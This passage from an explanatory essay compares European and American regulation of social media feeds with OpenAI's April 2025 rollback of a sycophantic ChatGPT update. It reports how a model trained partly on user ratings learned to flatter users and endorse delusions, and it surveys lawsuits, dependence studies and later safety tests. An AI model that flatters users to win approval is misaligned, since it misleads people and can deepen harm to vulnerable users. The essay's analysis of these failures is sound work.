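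Dittmer, who writes about Amnesty International's research on TikTok, thinks the European law wrongly puts the burden of proof on regulators. Platforms write their own risk reports, and regulators must then prove that the reports or safeguards are inadequate, without having set clear standards first. She wants binding design rules, and she wants companies to have to prove that they comply. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would partly do this by forbidding platforms to rely only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

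In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft of the AI Act that listed the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as "high-risk", alongside AI used in areas such as hiring and education. Providers would have had to manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. The final law, adopted in 2024, left these systems off the list. The omission is weak evidence of how dangerous legislators thought feeds were, because the DSA already covered the same platforms. The DSA therefore remains the main European law on the risks of ranking.

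### Polarisation without a plaintiff

| | What someone has to prove | Is an injured person needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in Los Angeles | Careless design or a missing warning was a substantial factor in harm to K.G.M. | Yes |
| Consumer protection in New Mexico | Meta misled the public about safety | No |
| Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA | A platform failed to assess or reduce a listed risk | No |

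Compulsive use suits a negligence claim fairly well, because the person who cannot stop can testify about what happened to her. Radicalisation is a less good fit, because the victim of an extremist attack, though obviously injured, would have to show that a feed was a substantial factor in what a stranger did, perhaps years after he first saw the videos.

An American could not sue over polarisation, and no jury could determine how much of the contempt between the two halves of the country came from Facebook. A state might bring a deception claim if a company lied about its own research on division, but the penalty would be for the lie rather than the division. Public nuisance looks more promising because it deals with harm to the public as a whole. But a feed, unlike lead paint, involves speech, so an order to make it less divisive would face the constitutional objections already raised against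 much milder rules.

The DSA does not name polarisation either, but its list of risks covers civic discourse and elections. A platform that had never studied whether its ranking promotes contemptuous posts might therefore breach Article 34, even though nobody has shown that such a feed divides a country. Requiring platforms to study this would be valuable, because they hold data that outsiders struggle to get.

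Article 35 would be harder to enforce. It calls for effective measures, but the Commission could check what a feed shows far more easily than whether the country had become less divided. A company might satisfy the Commission with a long report and evidence of fewer hostile posts, much as TikTok cited removals that did not measure the danger.

The three TikTok findings all concern well-being or the protection of minors, where almost everyone agrees on which outcomes are bad. People agree much less about civic discourse. The DSA lists risks to both civic discourse and freedom of expression, so a platform that demoted a striking union's posts to reduce hostility would lower one listed risk by raising another, and the Act does not specify how to weigh them.

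## When chatbots were tuned to please their users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company recognised this as a safety problem without being told by a regulator, and withdrew the update within days. A week after the launch, it announced that such behaviour could block future releases. The chatbot had learned partly from users' approval, much as feeds learn from users' attention. Yet disputes over whether feeds are a safety matter have lasted for years. TikTok, for example, disputes the European Commission's charge that its recommendations endanger users.

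### The update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

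In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

To make an update, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

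For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and it could answer frankly or flatter her.

| | Primary score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total score once ratings count for more than 37.5% of it, although the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

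The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users or answer badly in dangerous situations, such as conversations about suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it.

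The only warning came from employees who chat with each new model before release to see how it behaves. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI trusted its figures over their unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether users approved of the model, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for winning approval. Learning to flatter would therefore improve a model's results on the test.

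OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good, but it remained the only judge of whether it was keeping this promise. OpenAI adopted this low standard of proof without identifying anyone the update had injured. In system-safety terms, it had decided to act on a hazard.

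### Lawsuits and a test for dependence

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Their complaint quotes months of his conversations with GPT-4o and alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the version OpenAI withdrew played no part in his death, and withdrawing it could not have removed any danger posed by earlier versions. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

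An older case involved Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, which left the speech question unresolved.

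On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which listed long conversations among the settings where its safeguards needed strengthening. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. The company defines emotional reliance as signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. If a user says she would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people, for example, OpenAI wants it to be friendly but also to encourage her to spend time with other people.

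OpenAI also estimated how many users showed possible signs of trouble in a given week:

- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent;
- 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figure that Bengio and colleagues cite;
- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Small detection errors can distort such estimates because the signs are rare. Among 10,000 users, 0.15% is 15 people. If the detection software wrongly flagged only one unaffected user in 1,000, about 10 of those 15 would be false alarms. The software also misses cases, and OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in crisis would use a popular chatbot anyway.

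The test results appeared in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a document in which a laboratory reports how it tested a model. Emotional reliance had its own row in the same table as extremism and self-harm. These are some of the scores, which give the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules:

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
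| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The scores in the first two rows jumped partly because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which kept the old scores low. Another AI model graded the answers. When clinicians compared answers themselves, they found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance than GPT-4o. That is a substantial improvement, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

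### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

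These results show why training on ratings is risky. But the results reflect what participants intended just after a conversation, and nobody checked whether they later lost friends.

Chatbots tuned to please their users also complicate a popular remedy for feeds, which is to rely on what users say they want, as the European Commission has asked TikTok to do. Users give a thumbs-up to say explicitly what they like, but using these ratings made sycophancy worse at OpenAI. People who dislike being provoked by a feed may still enjoy hearing from a chatbot that they are right.

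Flattery can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a woman thinks her new theory of physics has an even chance of being correct. She believes the chatbot agrees with 80% of correct theories and 20% of wrong ones, so each time it agrees, she should multiply her odds by four. After it has agreed three times, the odds are 64 to 1 and she is more than 98% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any theory, its agreement is not evidence and the odds are still even. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, cite a formal result by Chandra and colleagues that a perfectly rational user can be trapped in this spiral of growing confidence even if she has been warned and the chatbot never invents a fact. It could, for instance, mention only the true facts that support her view.

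Ifländer and colleagues also summarise an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from conversations of people who had suffered harm while using chatbots. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so, and they facilitated violence in a third of the conversations that involved violent thoughts. The analysis covers only people who had been harmed, so it can't show how common such cases are.

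### Companionship and dependence

Dependence takes longer to develop, so it is harder to study in an experiment. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

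The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The same problem affects surveys of social media and depression. To find out whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

A study cited by Ifländer and colleagues used a change to the companion app Replika as a natural experiment. It found that users felt the altered chatbot was a different being and mourned the old one. The same researchers found that users of a companion app felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend. If so, a company that makes a companion less absorbing may hurt the people who depend on it most, whereas showing fewer videos of one kind in a feed is unlikely to cause anyone grief.

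### What the laboratories test now

By September 2026 tests of this kind were routine, although laboratories classified them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance as one of six categories in a set of tests for users under 18, and reports better scores than for the previous model in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. OpenAI also runs tests in which simulated users try to elicit bad answers about mental health over a conversation.

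Anthropic has treated sycophancy largely as a question of alignment. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy alongside the capacity for sabotage. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in the preceding Sonnet model, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for those that are too discouraging or moralising. Measuring both is sensible because a chatbot that disparaged every idea could get a perfect score on a test for flattery alone.

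Testing a model on single messages can miss most of the failures that appear in longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports tests on suicide and self-harm. 99.3% of the model's answers to single risky messages were harmless. When a simulated user kept the conversation going, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of conversations, or 94% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. The margins of error are wide, and a conversation offers more chances to fail than a single message does.

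Keough (2026) objects in *The Granularity Gap* that pass-or-fail tests hide degrees of flattery. His audit scored 8,830 answers from eight versions of Google's Gemini on five-point scales, including one for sycophancy and one for truthfulness. But even graded scores describe only what a model wrote. A laboratory would have to follow a chatbot's users for months to learn whether it makes them dependent.

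### Affective safety

Ifländer and colleagues want safety researchers to treat emotional harm as a field of its own. They call a system affectively unsafe if it causes harm in normal use by inferring, optimising or influencing people's emotions. The definition covers recommender systems as well as chatbots, and one of their examples is the death of Molly Russell.

They ask how a system changes the person using it, whereas existing research on engagement covers changes in behaviour, such as longer sessions. They describe three types of harm. A user's feelings may gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of her own history. A system may misread the emotions of whole groups, for example by attributing anger to Black people. A chatbot may also damage its user's relationships, which harms people who have never used it. For example, a man who consults a flattering chatbot after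 every argument with his wife may enjoy the reassurance while she is worse off.

An effect can count as harm under this definition even if the user does not recognise it. The definition therefore covers people the York group's test of distress would miss, such as a contented user who has stopped seeing friends. It also gives the assessor a great deal of power, because the assessor has to judge that her contentment isn't really her own. The paper offers no measure of this and says suitable benchmarks do not yet exist. It is better at explaining why testing single answers is a mistake than at defining when a system has failed.

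Some lawmakers have begun to regulate dependence on chatbots directly. Ifländer and colleagues report that Chinese rules issued in 2026 require human-like AI services to set emotional boundaries and prevent overdependence, and that California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. They add that none of these rules covers recommender systems.

### Why the chatbot and not the feed?

One possible explanation is that anyone could see the fault. A user who got an absurdly flattering reply could post a screenshot, and readers needed no statistics to understand it. A feed's harm may lie in a sequence of 200 videos that are each unobjectionable, and only the company has a record of the sequence. The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI responded within days to flattery, which shows up in one reply. It was already researching emotional reliance, which builds up over weeks, in April,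 but didn't add a required test for it until October.

The visibility of a chatbot's replies helps explain why OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, but it is a weaker explanation for why the problem was called a safety failure. Auditors have also published many recordings of what TikTok shows to accounts posing as teenagers, and the list of posts in Molly Russell's account was as clear as any chat transcript. Platforms have responded to such evidence by adding filters and reminders, but they have not let safety test results block a change to the ranking.

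Another explanation is that OpenAI's own model wrote the words. Meta can blame a harmful picture on the user who posted it, and American law largely protects the company in such cases, but OpenAI had nobody else to blame. This difference matters in court, as the ruling in Garcia's case suggests, but it can't be the whole reason for the label. OpenAI's models had also been writing false statements for years, yet until May 2025 the company used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress and did not block launches over them. Autoplay and notifications are also entirely the platforms' own work, and few platforms have treated them as safety defects.

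The third explanation is that OpenAI already had safety staff and required models to pass tests before release, so it could add a test for sycophancy once it accepted that sycophancy was dangerous. Platforms also employ safety staff and run A/B tests, but they adjust their ranking weights constantly, often with no point at which a failed safety test would stop a change. OpenAI also had a written standard, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly contradicted it. A feed that maximises viewing time, by contrast, may be doing what its owner intended.

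The release process did not catch the problem, and managers overruled the employees who sensed it. So the third explanation accounts for what OpenAI did after the public complained, and the first explains why the public complained so soon. Character.AI offers a rough check because its chatbots also generated their own text and left transcripts, but it was an entertainment company without a frontier laboratory's release tests. It did not bar under-18s from open-ended chats until November 2025, 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death and a year after his mother sued.

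Cost probably mattered too. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day and lose little, since most of its revenue came from subscriptions, not advertising. A platform that stopped ranking by engagement would be changing the basis of its business. Flattery was also easy to condemn, because almost nobody argues that a chatbot should support delusions. If the update had instead made users more hostile to the other political party, OpenAI would have had to decide how much hostility was too much, and the safety label might have come later.
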